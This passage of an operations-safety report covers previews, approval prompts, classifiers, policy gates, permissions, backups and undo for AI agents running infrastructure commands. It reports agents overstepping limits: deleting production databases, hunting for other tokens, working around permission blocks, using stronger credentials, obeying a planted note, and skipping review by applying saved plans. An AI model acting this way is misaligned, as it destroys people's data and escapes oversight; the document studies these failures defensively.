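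None of the field studies measures the damage done by repairs, and a shorter resolution time can hide it. If an operator clears a full disk by deleting the write-ahead log, the ticket closes early and lowers the average resolution time, even if the deletion damaged the backups.

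## Checks before a command runs: dry runs, approvals and filters

Reading an assistant's advice carefully is a weak check, because a wrong command often comes with a sensible explanation. Finding out what the command would affect is usually better. A dry run can show this for some commands. For the rest, a person or a program has to decide whether the command may run. These checks take time, which is a serious drawback if customers are waiting.

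### Terraform and Kubernetes previews

`terraform plan` reads the current state of the existing resources, compares the configuration with Terraform's records, and lists the changes that would make the resources match the configuration. It changes nothing, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. If the operator then runs plain `terraform apply`, Terraform makes a new plan and asks them to approve that one. The new plan may be different if a colleague has changed something in the meantime, so HashiCorp advises reading the final plan again.

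Operators can run exactly the plan they reviewed by saving it with `terraform plan -out=tfplan`, reading it with `terraform show tfplan`, and then running `terraform apply tfplan`. HashiCorp documents that Terraform then makes only the changes listed in the file. However, Terraform also skips the confirmation prompt, because it treats passing the file as approval (HashiCorp, *terraform apply command*). An agent that saves a plan and applies it in its next command therefore avoids human review without using `-auto-approve`.

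Terraform can detect that a saved plan is out of date. Every state file carries a "lineage", set when Terraform first creates the state, and a "serial" number that rises with each new version. An answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that the plan file records both and that Terraform compares them with the latest state before applying. HashiCorp's hosted service automatically discards a saved plan if the state changes before someone confirms it, according to HashiCorp's *modes and options*. These checks protect against changes made through Terraform, but they would not detect a change someone made by hand in the cloud provider's console after the plan, since that doesn't update the state file.

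Kubernetes can preview a change on its server. It fills in default values, validates the request and passes it through the cluster's admission rules, which can alter or reject it. The server then returns the result without storing it, as Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes. The command `kubectl diff` shows how the result differs from what is in the cluster now. This is a good way to catch a misspelled field or a broken rule.

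Much of a change's effect in Kubernetes comes after the server stores it, when programs called controllers act on it. The documentation for Knative, a project for running web services on Kubernetes, notes that during a server-side dry run controllers do nothing, no pods start, and nothing contacts external systems. An operator who previews the deletion of a volume claim will therefore see that the claim would be deleted, but not that the system would then delete the disk behind it.

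### Previews for files and data

The file-copying tool rsync has a `--delete` option that removes anything at the destination that is missing from the source. If an operator tries to refresh a backup when the source disk has failed to attach, the source directory is empty and the command would delete the entire backup. With `--dry-run` and `-v`, rsync lists every file it would remove, and thousands of deletions are hard to miss. Without `-v`, the dry run normally prints nothing, which is easy to mistake for "no changes".

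`git clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track, so Git has no copy to restore. Its `-n` option lists what it would delete, but the list is accurate only if the other options match those of the real run. An operator who previews with `git clean -nd` and then runs `git clean -fdx` also deletes the files that Git ignores, which often include the `.env` file with the project's passwords.

For data in a database, an operator can make the change inside a transaction, look at the number of affected rows and roll it back:

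```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'pending';
ROLLBACK;
```

If the operator expected to delete about 40 stuck orders and the database reports 48,000, the condition is wrong, and rolling back the transaction restores the rows. The check depends on having an expected number, and it helps to write that number down before running the preview, since almost any count can seem plausible afterwards.

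This preview locks the deleted rows until the rollback, so a slow one can make customers wait. The count also leaves out rows that cascading deletes remove from other tables. If an agent's tool opens a new database connection for each command, `BEGIN` applies to one connection and `DELETE` runs on another, where it takes effect immediately. The whole sequence has to go through a single connection.

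In MySQL, testing a command in a transaction and then rolling it back doesn't work for changes to the structure of the database. `ALTER TABLE` and `DROP TABLE` commit immediately, along with any earlier work in the same transaction. If a script deletes some rows, alters a table and then rolls back, the database keeps both changes, including the deletion that the operator only meant to test.

### Commands that have no preview

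`rm` has no dry run. An operator can list the directory first, which would reveal an attached disk, but has no similar way to find out whether a server will start again after a restart. A command that sounds like a harmless preview can still change data, as when a Prisma "diff" emptied a live database.

Even an accurate preview can be out of date by the time the command runs. During an outage, a standby database server can become the primary within seconds, and a command that was safe to run on it a minute earlier would then destroy live data. Immediately before running the command, the operator should check in the same terminal which machine and database they are connected to. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT pg_is_in_recovery();` returns true on a standby and false on a primary.

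### The plan nobody read at DataTalks.Club

`terraform destroy` first makes a plan, which would have listed everything the command went on to delete, including the production database and private network. Grigorev believed that all of these resources were duplicates.

The names might not have alarmed him, because Terraform had created the duplicates from the same configuration and many would have had the same names. But Amazon gives each private network its own identifier, which the plan would have shown. He could have compared it with the identifier of the live site's network in a minute or two, and a match would have shown that these were not the duplicates. The resources for the new website were probably also missing from the plan, since the state file came from the old laptop.

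A saved plan could also have helped. If the agent had saved a destroy plan while the state file still listed only the duplicates, Terraform should have rejected that plan once the old state file was in place, because the two files would have had different lineages. Instead, the agent ran `terraform destroy` after the old file was in place. That command makes a new plan from the current state file, so Terraform had no mismatch to detect.

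Either method requires a pause between the plan and the change. Earlier that evening, a plan had shown the unexpected duplicates, but the agent was already creating them while Grigorev thought about it.

### When a check is worth the time

If a service is down, ten minutes of checking can mean ten more minutes of lost sales. A simple rule is to check if

*p × c × L > t × k*

where *p* is the probability that the advice is wrong, *c* is the share of such errors that the check catches, *L* is the average loss if the operator follows wrong advice, *t* is the number of minutes the check takes, and *k* is the cost of a minute of outage.

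Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance the advice is wrong, the check catches 80% of errors, and a wrong command would cost $500,000. Checking then prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $20,000. If the check takes 10 minutes and the outage costs $1,000 a minute, the delay costs $10,000, so the operator should check. If a wrong command would cost only $5,000, the expected loss prevented falls to $200 and the operator should go ahead without checking.

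With these numbers, a full review breaks even at a loss of $250,000 and a one-minute check at $25,000, so a quick look at a row count or an identifier is worthwhile far more often.

Nobody will know *p* precisely during an outage, but the rule can still be useful. In the first example, the check is worthwhile unless the chance of an error is below 2.5%. An operator working on an unfamiliar system, with advice from an assistant that can't see it, can hardly be that sure. The share *c* depends on the type of error. A row count will catch a condition that matches too many rows, but it may not catch a connection to the wrong copy of the same database.

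Waiting also often costs less than it seems to. A colleague may be able to divert traffic or roll back a release while the operator checks the deletion. In several of the published cases, there was no outage to prolong. The DataTalks.Club site was working when the agent ran `terraform destroy`, and PocketOS's customers had noticed nothing wrong. If a developer's time costs $2 a minute, a ten-minute check costs $20. With the same *p* and *c*, the check would be worthwhile if the possible loss were above $500.

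### Approval prompts and fatigue

In manual approval mode, Claude Code asks its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless and ought to be approved, so these figures don't prove that people are careless.

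Anthropic commissioned an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing dozens of harmless ones.

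The testers had no data of their own at stake, so an engineer responsible for production would probably do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these prompts with its own classifier. But even if engineers did three times as well as the testers, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Many users don't see approval prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and that about half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allow any Python or Node program, which amounts to allowing almost anything.

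People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. This could be because a plan contains more to disagree with, but people may also read one plan more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of an afternoon. If so, an operator is better off approving a saved Terraform plan once than a hundred separate commands.

The content of the approval prompt also matters, because "Run `terraform destroy`?" gives an operator almost nothing to check. A better prompt might read "Destroy 94 resources, including the live site's database; state file changed four minutes ago". The program around the agent can gather those facts directly, without relying on the agent's summary.

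A second reviewer can help if they look at different evidence. Two reviewers who each catch half of all errors will together catch three-quarters if their mistakes are independent, but if both read the same wrong summary, the second may add almost nothing. In Skitka's flight simulator study, a second crew member made no detectable difference. An engineer reviewing a deletion should open the plan or query the database personally, and should be free of other work while doing it. Amazon's new requirement for peer review of production access will be more effective if reviewers do this than if they only read the request.

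### An approver that does not get tired

Wang and colleagues tested confirmation under ideal conditions. In some of their replications, a simulated user approved only the actions that the task had asked for. Each of the five models was tested in 27 such sessions, and none caused any harm. At the models' overall harm rates, between five and nine of every 27 sessions would have ended in harm, though the rate for these particular replications may have been lower.

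A real operator will not match the simulated user, which never got tired and always compared the action with the task. Even that much care would not be enough if the task itself asked for a harmful step, as it did in many of the sessions that Wang and colleagues replayed. For example, a user who asks an agent to run the tests will approve running them, even if doing so causes harm.

Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished the user's task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited at the confirmation step, or that the user declined something the task needed. During an outage, stopping a repair halfway could be worse than not starting it.

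This drop in completion may be specific to the model. The other four models finished a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, finished 21 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 154 of 234 without it. But the tasks in the two groups were different, so neither the drop nor the gains reliably measure the effect of confirmation.

The same study tested other defences, taken from the incident reports or from vendors' fixes. It also tested most of them against an "adaptive" version of the scenario, designed to get past the defence. The table gives the total results for all five models.

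| Defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm in the adaptive version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on the tools, such as lists of allowed actions, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by the simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

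Checks on the tools worked well until the same harmful action took a slightly different form. Filters that match the wording of a command generally have this weakness, because they miss other commands with the same effect. They are still useful against ordinary mistakes, where nobody is trying to get past them, but an agent looking for another way to finish its task could bypass a filter by accident.

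An approval has to be precise about what it covers. In one replication, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, checked at every use. Approving a saved Terraform plan has a similar advantage over giving general permission to run `terraform apply`, because the approval covers specific changes.

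### Letting a classifier approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model acting as a classifier makes most approval decisions. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Edits within the project and actions that only read files run without this check. Shell commands and other riskier actions go through a fast first stage that leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about anything the first one flagged.

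Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real actions by its own staff. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share missed by the two stages together could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

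In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had approved the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history. A classifier could likewise misread Grigorev's agreement to delete the duplicates as agreement to delete whatever was in the state file.

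The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision, and leaves out the output because an attacker may have planted instructions in it. These exclusions are sensible, but they often leave the classifier without the information needed to check whether the agent has the right target. For instance, it would receive the command `terraform destroy`, but not the list of resources in the state file. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier the repository's current status before commands like `git reset --hard`.

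Auto mode seems well suited to some of the mistakes in the published cases. Anthropic's internal log includes an incident where an agent hit an authentication error and began searching files for other tokens, much as the agent did at PocketOS. Auto mode's classifier is designed to block this. In another session, it stopped commands that would have killed processes across roughly two thousand pods and shut down training jobs that were still running.

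In the experiment with the paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having a tired person review commands after the classifier would have added very little protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This is consistent with the experiment if they review a few important changes closely rather than hundreds of routine ones.

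Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

### Writing rules for a policy gate

A policy gate compares each proposed action with a set of rules, such as "permanently deletes data" or "changes production", and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 decision models in this role, along with two general language models. A decision model takes an action and a list of questions and returns a probability for each question, rather than writing text.

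The test used 2,643 invented actions, some dangerous and others harmless but built to look dangerous, such as a dry run or a note that quotes a deletion command. Beno compared rules written as a single sentence with rules that added examples of what they cover and what they don't.

With the examples, one model, Jev 1.14, detected 98.2% of dangerous properties, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Detection improved on all 23 models still available for this comparison. The strongest models did just as well when the examples described operations in general terms instead of naming commands, so they were not simply matching words.

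A change to a filter rarely improves detection and reduces false alarms together, since a stricter filter normally catches more but also raises more false alarms. The likely reason is that a short rule leaves it unclear which commands are covered. "Permanently deletes data" could include emptying a temporary folder, and different models will classify that case differently.

These results probably overstate how well a gate would work in practice. The actions were synthetic, and other models labelled them using guidelines that resembled the longer rules, so some of what counted as errors under the short rules may have been reasonable interpretations. Beno also develops a product of this kind. On 16 new scenarios, Jev 1.14 still interrupted fewer harmless actions with the examples than without them (4 of 60 versus 15 of 60).

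Even a good gate can contribute to approval fatigue, because someone who has just dismissed dozens of false alarms is unlikely to pay much attention to the next prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A gate that interrupts 4.8% of harmless commands would then raise about 48 false alarms for every dangerous command, while one that interrupts 0.4% would raise about four. Real commands are mostly easier to judge than Beno's, so a real gate might interrupt fewer than 4.8% of harmless commands.

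A gate also needs to receive the whole action. When Beno cut very long actions short, detection fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for most of the models, though only 20 actions were long enough for this test. In the main runs, the gate received the command and a few details such as the working directory, but not the project's files or the user's request. It can therefore recognise that `terraform destroy` is destructive much more easily than that the target is wrong.

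### A fixed list of actions

Another approach is to stop the assistant from writing commands at all. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built a system for responding to security alerts. Its language model can only choose from six actions: block a network address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the system has prepared.

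The model supplies the action and its target, such as a network address. Ordinary software checks that the action is on a list of allowed actions and that the target has the right format, then fills in a prepared command. Before running the command, the software also checks that it uses an approved program and contains no suspicious characters. These steps prevent the model from introducing a new command, even if it misinterprets the alert.

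In a test with three simulated attacks, the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 cases, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. In one case, it correctly chose to kill a process but took the target from the wrong part of the alert. In the remaining four, an attacker was misusing a valid account, and the model proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled the user. All 41 proposals waited for human approval, and none ran.

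Koutidis and colleagues conclude that their design kept both kinds of error contained. This is true of the error that named the wrong process, because the target had the wrong format and the software would have rejected it. The conclusion is less convincing for the other four, because the list limits the damage a wrong choice can do but doesn't ensure that the choice is right. Blocking an address was on the list and the address was valid, so if someone had approved the command, it would have run and the attacker would still have had a working account.

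The format check also doesn't catch a wrong target. "Delete a file" is on the list, so a correctly written path to the wrong file would pass. Agents in the SRE-Marathon benchmark also worked from a fixed set of tools but still often changed services that needed no repair.

A short list also rules out many useful repairs. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that patching software or rolling back a configuration would need a longer list or a person's approval. Google's standard mitigations, such as draining traffic, would be a good starting point for outages. They are usually easy to reverse, so if an assistant picks the wrong one, the operator will normally lose a few minutes but no data.

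## Limiting the damage and getting the data back: permissions, backups and undo

No check catches every bad command before it runs. If one does run, the damage depends on what it can reach and whether anyone can restore what it destroys. Operators can limit access and prepare for recovery in advance, when nobody is waiting for a service to come back.

### Testing mistakes on real databases

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much the damage depends on the model, its permissions and the database engine (such as PostgreSQL or MySQL). They registered their hypotheses and decision rules before the main runs (preregistration), which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

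The first of the study's two layers uses no model. The researchers wrote 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting every row or running a staging cleanup against production. A script applied them to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, then tried to recover the data with each engine's own tools. The researchers repeated this with different permissions, and with and without a backup.

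The second layer uses a live agent and nine engines. Six open models, small enough to run on one laptop, worked on the database of an invented online shop. Most tasks contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. In one, the disk was 95% full and the agent had to free space. In another, it had to remove everything from production that was not on a list, and the list left out a backup copy of the orders table.

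To measure damage, the researchers marked one row in 50 as protected and compared the database before and after each trial. They counted a permanent loss if protected rows were still missing or wrongly altered after the recovery attempt. They ignored the agent's account of what it had done.

### Which data came back

In the scripted layer, when there was no backup, only one of 21 mistakes destroyed data on some of the four engines but not others. That mistake was dropping a table inside a transaction. Rolling back the transaction restores the table in PostgreSQL and SQLite but not in MySQL or MariaDB. None of the four engines had a built-in way to reverse a mistake once it was final.

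With the minimum backup that each vendor documents, all four engines recovered every protected row. PostgreSQL, for example, permanently lost protected rows in 17 of 21 mistakes without a backup and in none with one. This shows that the documented steps work, but the test was easy because the researchers took each backup just after loading the data and nothing else changed before the mistake.

On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the scripted mistakes survived the restore because the backup covered only the shop's databases. After restoring either engine from such a backup, an operator should check the list of accounts separately.

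With live agents, the engines differed much more. The table gives the share of trials that ended in permanent loss, usually out of 432 per engine and account type. The default account is the one in each vendor's quick-start guide, often with full administrator rights. The limited account mostly follows the vendor's advice on least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. "Original rows" leaves out trials that lost only the backup copy of the orders table.

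| Engine | Any protected rows, default account | Any protected rows, limited account | Original rows, default account | Original rows, limited account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
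| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | Has no accounts | About 6% | Has no accounts |

Agents destroyed protected rows on Cassandra in 62 of the 432 trials with the default account, about as often as on PostgreSQL. But Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the researchers recovered everything from those snapshots. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, so an operator who notices in that time can restore it. It has no equivalent for emptied tables or deleted rows. The researchers started recovery within seconds of each mistake, so these results apply to an operator who notices almost immediately.

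With the default accounts, the agent destroyed only the backup copy in 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss. In 154 of these, it was carrying out the tidying task, with instructions to remove everything not on the list. In the other 61, it deleted the copy to free disk space. In all 215, the shop's orders were intact but no longer had a backup. An agent or a new colleague can easily mistake a backup stored beside the live data for clutter.

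Valkey's losses had a different cause. One Valkey server holds several numbered databases, and every connection starts in database 0. The researchers had put production there, so when an agent emptied "the database" without first switching to staging, it emptied production. This caused 23 of Valkey's 57 losses, and a command that empties every database on the server caused another 15. The researchers chose this layout, but a real company could easily have the same one.

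The models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, yet they still destroyed data there. Emptying a whole database can take a single word, so a model can do it without knowing the engine's query language well enough to make a precise change.

### What least privilege stopped

In the scripted layer, the limited accounts blocked every attempt to drop a table or change its structure. They blocked only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates, because the vendors advise letting an application delete and update rows.

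The live trials showed the same gap. On PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, the limited account made almost no difference to the loss of original rows. Many of these losses came from an instruction to delete cancelled orders, which the researchers had planted in a support note. Others came from agents that worked around the restrictions. In the disk-space task, some agents deleted rows from a table after the database blocked them from emptying or dropping it. This happened in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

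On Valkey and Kafka, the limited account eliminated the loss of original rows because it blocked the commands that had caused nearly all the damage, such as emptying a database or deleting a Kafka topic (a named stream of records). Operators should therefore withhold permission for any operation that could do serious harm, even if the vendor's standard recipe allows it. The standard recipes suit applications, which have to delete rows as part of their normal work, but an agent investigating slow checkouts usually doesn't need to.

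The restrictions seem to have interfered little with ordinary tasks, where success fell by at most nine percentage points. On three of the engines, though, the models did too badly for any drop to show. A limited account also blocks legitimate changes to a table's structure, so someone else has to make them.

No setting in the scripted layer stopped the staging cleanup from running against production, because the account could edit both environments and the filters did not flag the commands. Agents also sometimes used more powerful credentials that were accessible to them, which bypasses any limit on their own account.

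The exact percentages are less certain than the mechanisms behind them. Commercial agents with stronger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, although the largest model tested lost data about as often as the smaller ones. Kaya and colleagues switched off MySQL's change log while loading the data and purged it before each trial. On a real server, that log is on by default and might have allowed much of the lost MySQL data to be recovered. They added the recovery step for Cassandra and ClickHouse, and the separate count of original rows, after seeing their first results.

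The 432 trials per cell also come from only 12 tasks, and repeating a task usually gave the same outcome, so they are much less informative than 432 independent trials would be. Loss rates varied about as much between models (3.0% to 16.8% with default accounts) as between engines. This table is a poor basis for choosing a database, but operators can rely on Cassandra's documented behavior of taking a snapshot before dropping a table.

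### Limiting what a credential can do

The database study covers only commands sent to the database. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agent deleted the storage or the whole database service from outside, so permissions inside the database would not have helped. Operators also need similar limits on their cloud and hosting accounts.

The simplest safeguard is to use separate credentials for production. If an agent working in staging holds only staging credentials, a command aimed at production fails with a permission error. This makes many wrong-target errors harmless. Separate credentials don't help when the agent has to work in production, as it does in most outages, or when it can read a file containing a production key.

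An agent rarely needs to change anything to diagnose a problem. A read-only account lets it examine logs, measurements and settings but not delete anything. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents that run networks and cloud systems, found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change systems. Restricting agents to read-only access therefore gives up relatively little that researchers have shown to work.

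A read-only agent can still do harm by running a query that further slows an overloaded database, or by reading passwords and customer data. Most importantly, it can recommend a bad command to a person whose account has full permissions. Read-only access for the assistant would not have prevented the incidents at Meta and Amazon.

When a repair does need a change, the operator can request short-lived elevated access, which lets them change one system and expires automatically after, say, 30 minutes. This removes the danger of a powerful token sitting in a forgotten file for months, as happened at PocketOS. It doesn't prevent mistakes during those 30 minutes, and a deletion can take far less time than that (nine seconds at PocketOS).

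The system that grants this access must also work during an outage, which the console for AWS's status page failed to do in 2017. Operators therefore need an emergency way to get access that does not depend on production and that records who used it.

### Making deletion harder

Many cloud databases have a deletion protection setting. While it is on, nobody can delete the database without first turning it off. At DataTalks.Club, the setting would have made `terraform destroy` fail at the database, though the command would probably still have deleted other resources, such as the load balancers.

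Deletion protection prevents someone from deleting the database as a whole, but not from dropping every table in it or deleting every row. An agent that has permission to change the database's settings can also turn the protection off, perhaps by following instructions in an error message, so the agent's account should not have that permission.

Terraform has its own setting, which goes in the configuration next to the resource it protects:

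```
lifecycle {
  prevent_destroy = true
}
```

Terraform then rejects any plan that would destroy that resource. The whole plan fails, so `terraform destroy` leaves the other resources alone too. But the protection lasts only while those lines are in the configuration. If a person or an agent with edit access removes the database's entire entry, the setting disappears with it, and Terraform will plan to destroy the database as usual. The setting also doesn't prevent deletions made outside Terraform, for example through the provider's website.

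These two settings work well together, because `prevent_destroy` stops the plan early and the provider's protection still applies if the configuration changes.

A soft delete lets the deletion go ahead but keeps the data for a fixed time. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs. The length of the delay should depend on how long a mistake might go unnoticed. Two days is plenty for a busy production database, because people notice within minutes that it is gone, but not for an archive that they open once a quarter.

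Soft deletion doesn't keep the service running, since the data is unavailable until someone restores it. It also may not help if an agent overwrites a good file with an empty one, because the system has deleted nothing. Only a feature that keeps old versions would help then. Soft-deleted data still takes up space, so during a disk-space emergency, an operator who sees no improvement may purge it permanently.

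### Putting backups out of reach

A backup is little use if the same mistake can delete it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that was rebuilding a test folder containing 614 links to the developer's working files. The agent's cleanup followed the links and deleted 48,218 of those files in less than two minutes. It also deleted the Git repository's stored history, so Git could still list thousands of filenames but could no longer restore the files' contents. The story comes from a Reddit post that no longer exists, so the details are uncertain.

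A law professor at the University of Chicago used Dropbox to recover a year of lecture notes that Claude had deleted while checking page numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Dropbox normally copies deletions as well as edits, so he presumably got the notes back because it also keeps deleted files for a while.

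A good place to keep a production system's backups is a second cloud account with its own administrators. Either that account fetches the copies, or production has permission to add backups but not to delete or overwrite them. To check this, an operator can list every credential that can delete the database and confirm that none of them can delete its backups. PocketOS's token would have failed this check because Railway stored the backups with the volume.

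Keeping backups in a separate account doesn't prevent the original deletion or make the restore faster. Damaged data also gets backed up along with everything else. If a bad update corrupts prices and nobody notices for 40 days, a company that keeps backups for 30 days has only corrupted copies left.

### How much data a restore loses

The recovery point is the latest moment to which an operator can restore the data. Everything written after it is lost. Suppose an online shop copies its database every night at 02:00 and someone deletes the database at 17:00. The shop loses 15 hours of orders, which is 3,000 orders at a rate of 200 an hour.

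The shop can shorten this gap by also saving the database's change log (in PostgreSQL, the write-ahead log). To restore the data, the operator loads the 02:00 copy and then replays the log up to just before the deletion. If the shop copies the log to separate storage every five minutes, it loses at most about five minutes of orders (roughly 17 orders).

| What the shop keeps | Latest recoverable moment | Orders lost |
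|---|---|---|
| A nightly copy at 02:00 | 02:00 | 3,000 |
| The nightly copy and the log, saved every five minutes | 16:55 or later | Up to about 17 |
| The same, and the server's own log survives | Just before 17:00 | Almost none |
| Only a second server that copies every change | None | All, because it copies the deletion too |

The third row applies if someone dropped a table but the server is intact, since the last few minutes of the log are still on its disk. The last row concerns a common misunderstanding. A second server that continuously copies the first protects well against hardware failure, but if it receives every change within a second, that includes a `DROP TABLE`.

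Many databases do not save their logs this way unless someone sets it up. Kaya and colleagues note that PostgreSQL's log archiving and MariaDB's change log are off by default, while MySQL's change log is on. An operator who turns on archiving in PostgreSQL can also set `archive_timeout` to 300 seconds, so that a server with new changes archives its log at least every five minutes. SQLite has no log to replay, so it can only be restored to the last copy.

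The operator also has to know when the mistake happened, because replaying too much of the log repeats the deletion. The agent may be unable to help. In the database study, at least 20% of the trials that caused damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before it could write a report. A separate, timestamped record of every command is more reliable.

If the mistake happened at 17:00 but nobody noticed until 18:00, restoring the whole database to 16:59 would discard an hour of good orders. It is usually better to restore onto a separate server and copy only the missing rows back into production. This takes longer and needs some care, since customers may have changed related records in the meantime.

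### Why only a tested restore counts

A message that a backup succeeded shows, at best, that a program ran and wrote a file, not that anyone can restore a working database from it. GitLab's regular backups, for example, did not exist when it needed them. In the disputed case of the Swedish television season, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays that the backup system had also failed, so the team had to re-edit the whole season from the raw footage.

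The only convincing test of a backup system is to restore the latest backup onto a separate server and use it. The operator should start the application, compare row counts with production, and check the date of the newest order. If that order is three weeks old, the backup job has probably been failing for three weeks. The operator should also time the restore, because a company that expects to recover in an hour may find that copying the data takes 18 hours, as it did at GitLab.

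A restore test should use only what would survive a real accident. If the password that decrypts the backup is stored only on the production server, the restore will work in tests, while that server still exists, but fail if someone deletes it.

Restoring a backup can destroy data. PostgreSQL's `pg_restore` has a `--clean` option that drops existing tables before recreating them, and the backup files from MySQL's standard tool normally do the same. A restore run on the wrong server can therefore replace current data with older data, so neither the test server nor an agent that runs the test should have credentials for production.

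### Letting an agent undo its own changes

A full restore can take hours, but changes to servers and settings are often much quicker to reverse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an operations agent, later tested on SREGym, that can undo its own repairs. Stratus divides the work between four agents. Two detect and diagnose faults and cannot change anything. A third plans and makes the repair, and a fourth undoes it if the system gets worse.

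To decide whether the system is worse, Stratus calculates a severity score for its state *s*:

*μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L*

Here *A* is the number of alerts, *V* is the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), *L* is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

Each repair attempt can contain at most 20 commands. Stratus records the system's state before the first command and recalculates the severity after the last one. If the severity has risen, Stratus undoes the whole attempt. In one example, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while programs restart, then lowers it to 11, so Stratus keeps the change. In another, the new version is broken and the severity rises to 30, so Stratus restores the state that scored 15. If undo always works, no attempt can leave the severity higher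 than it was when the incident began.

Before each change, Stratus saves the current state of whatever it is about to alter on a stack. To undo an attempt, it reverses the latest change first and works backwards. The order matters if the agent altered the same setting twice, because reversing the earlier change first would leave the setting at its intermediate value.

Stratus also rejects actions that can't be undone, or replaces them with ones that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This is a good rule for people too, as long as the backup volume has enough space.

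Chen and colleagues tested what undo adds on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o.

| Version of Stratus | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undoes a failed attempt, then tries again | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Tries again without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Makes only one attempt | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Retrying barely helped unless Stratus first undid the failed attempt. This probably applies to people too, since every failed fix adds its own effects to the original fault. But the result comes from only 13 problems and a model from 2024. On a second benchmark, ITBench, Stratus solved half of 18 problems, but in eight of them it relied on the artificial fault disappearing when it restarted the failing program, whereas many real faults would come back.

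The promise never to make things worse applies only between attempts, so customers would still experience the severity of 30 until the undo finished. The severity score also doesn't count lost data. If an agent deleted PostgreSQL's write-ahead log to free space on a full disk, the alert would stop, the severity would fall, and Stratus would keep the change. Stratus relies on its ban on irreversible actions to prevent this, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may miss some of them.

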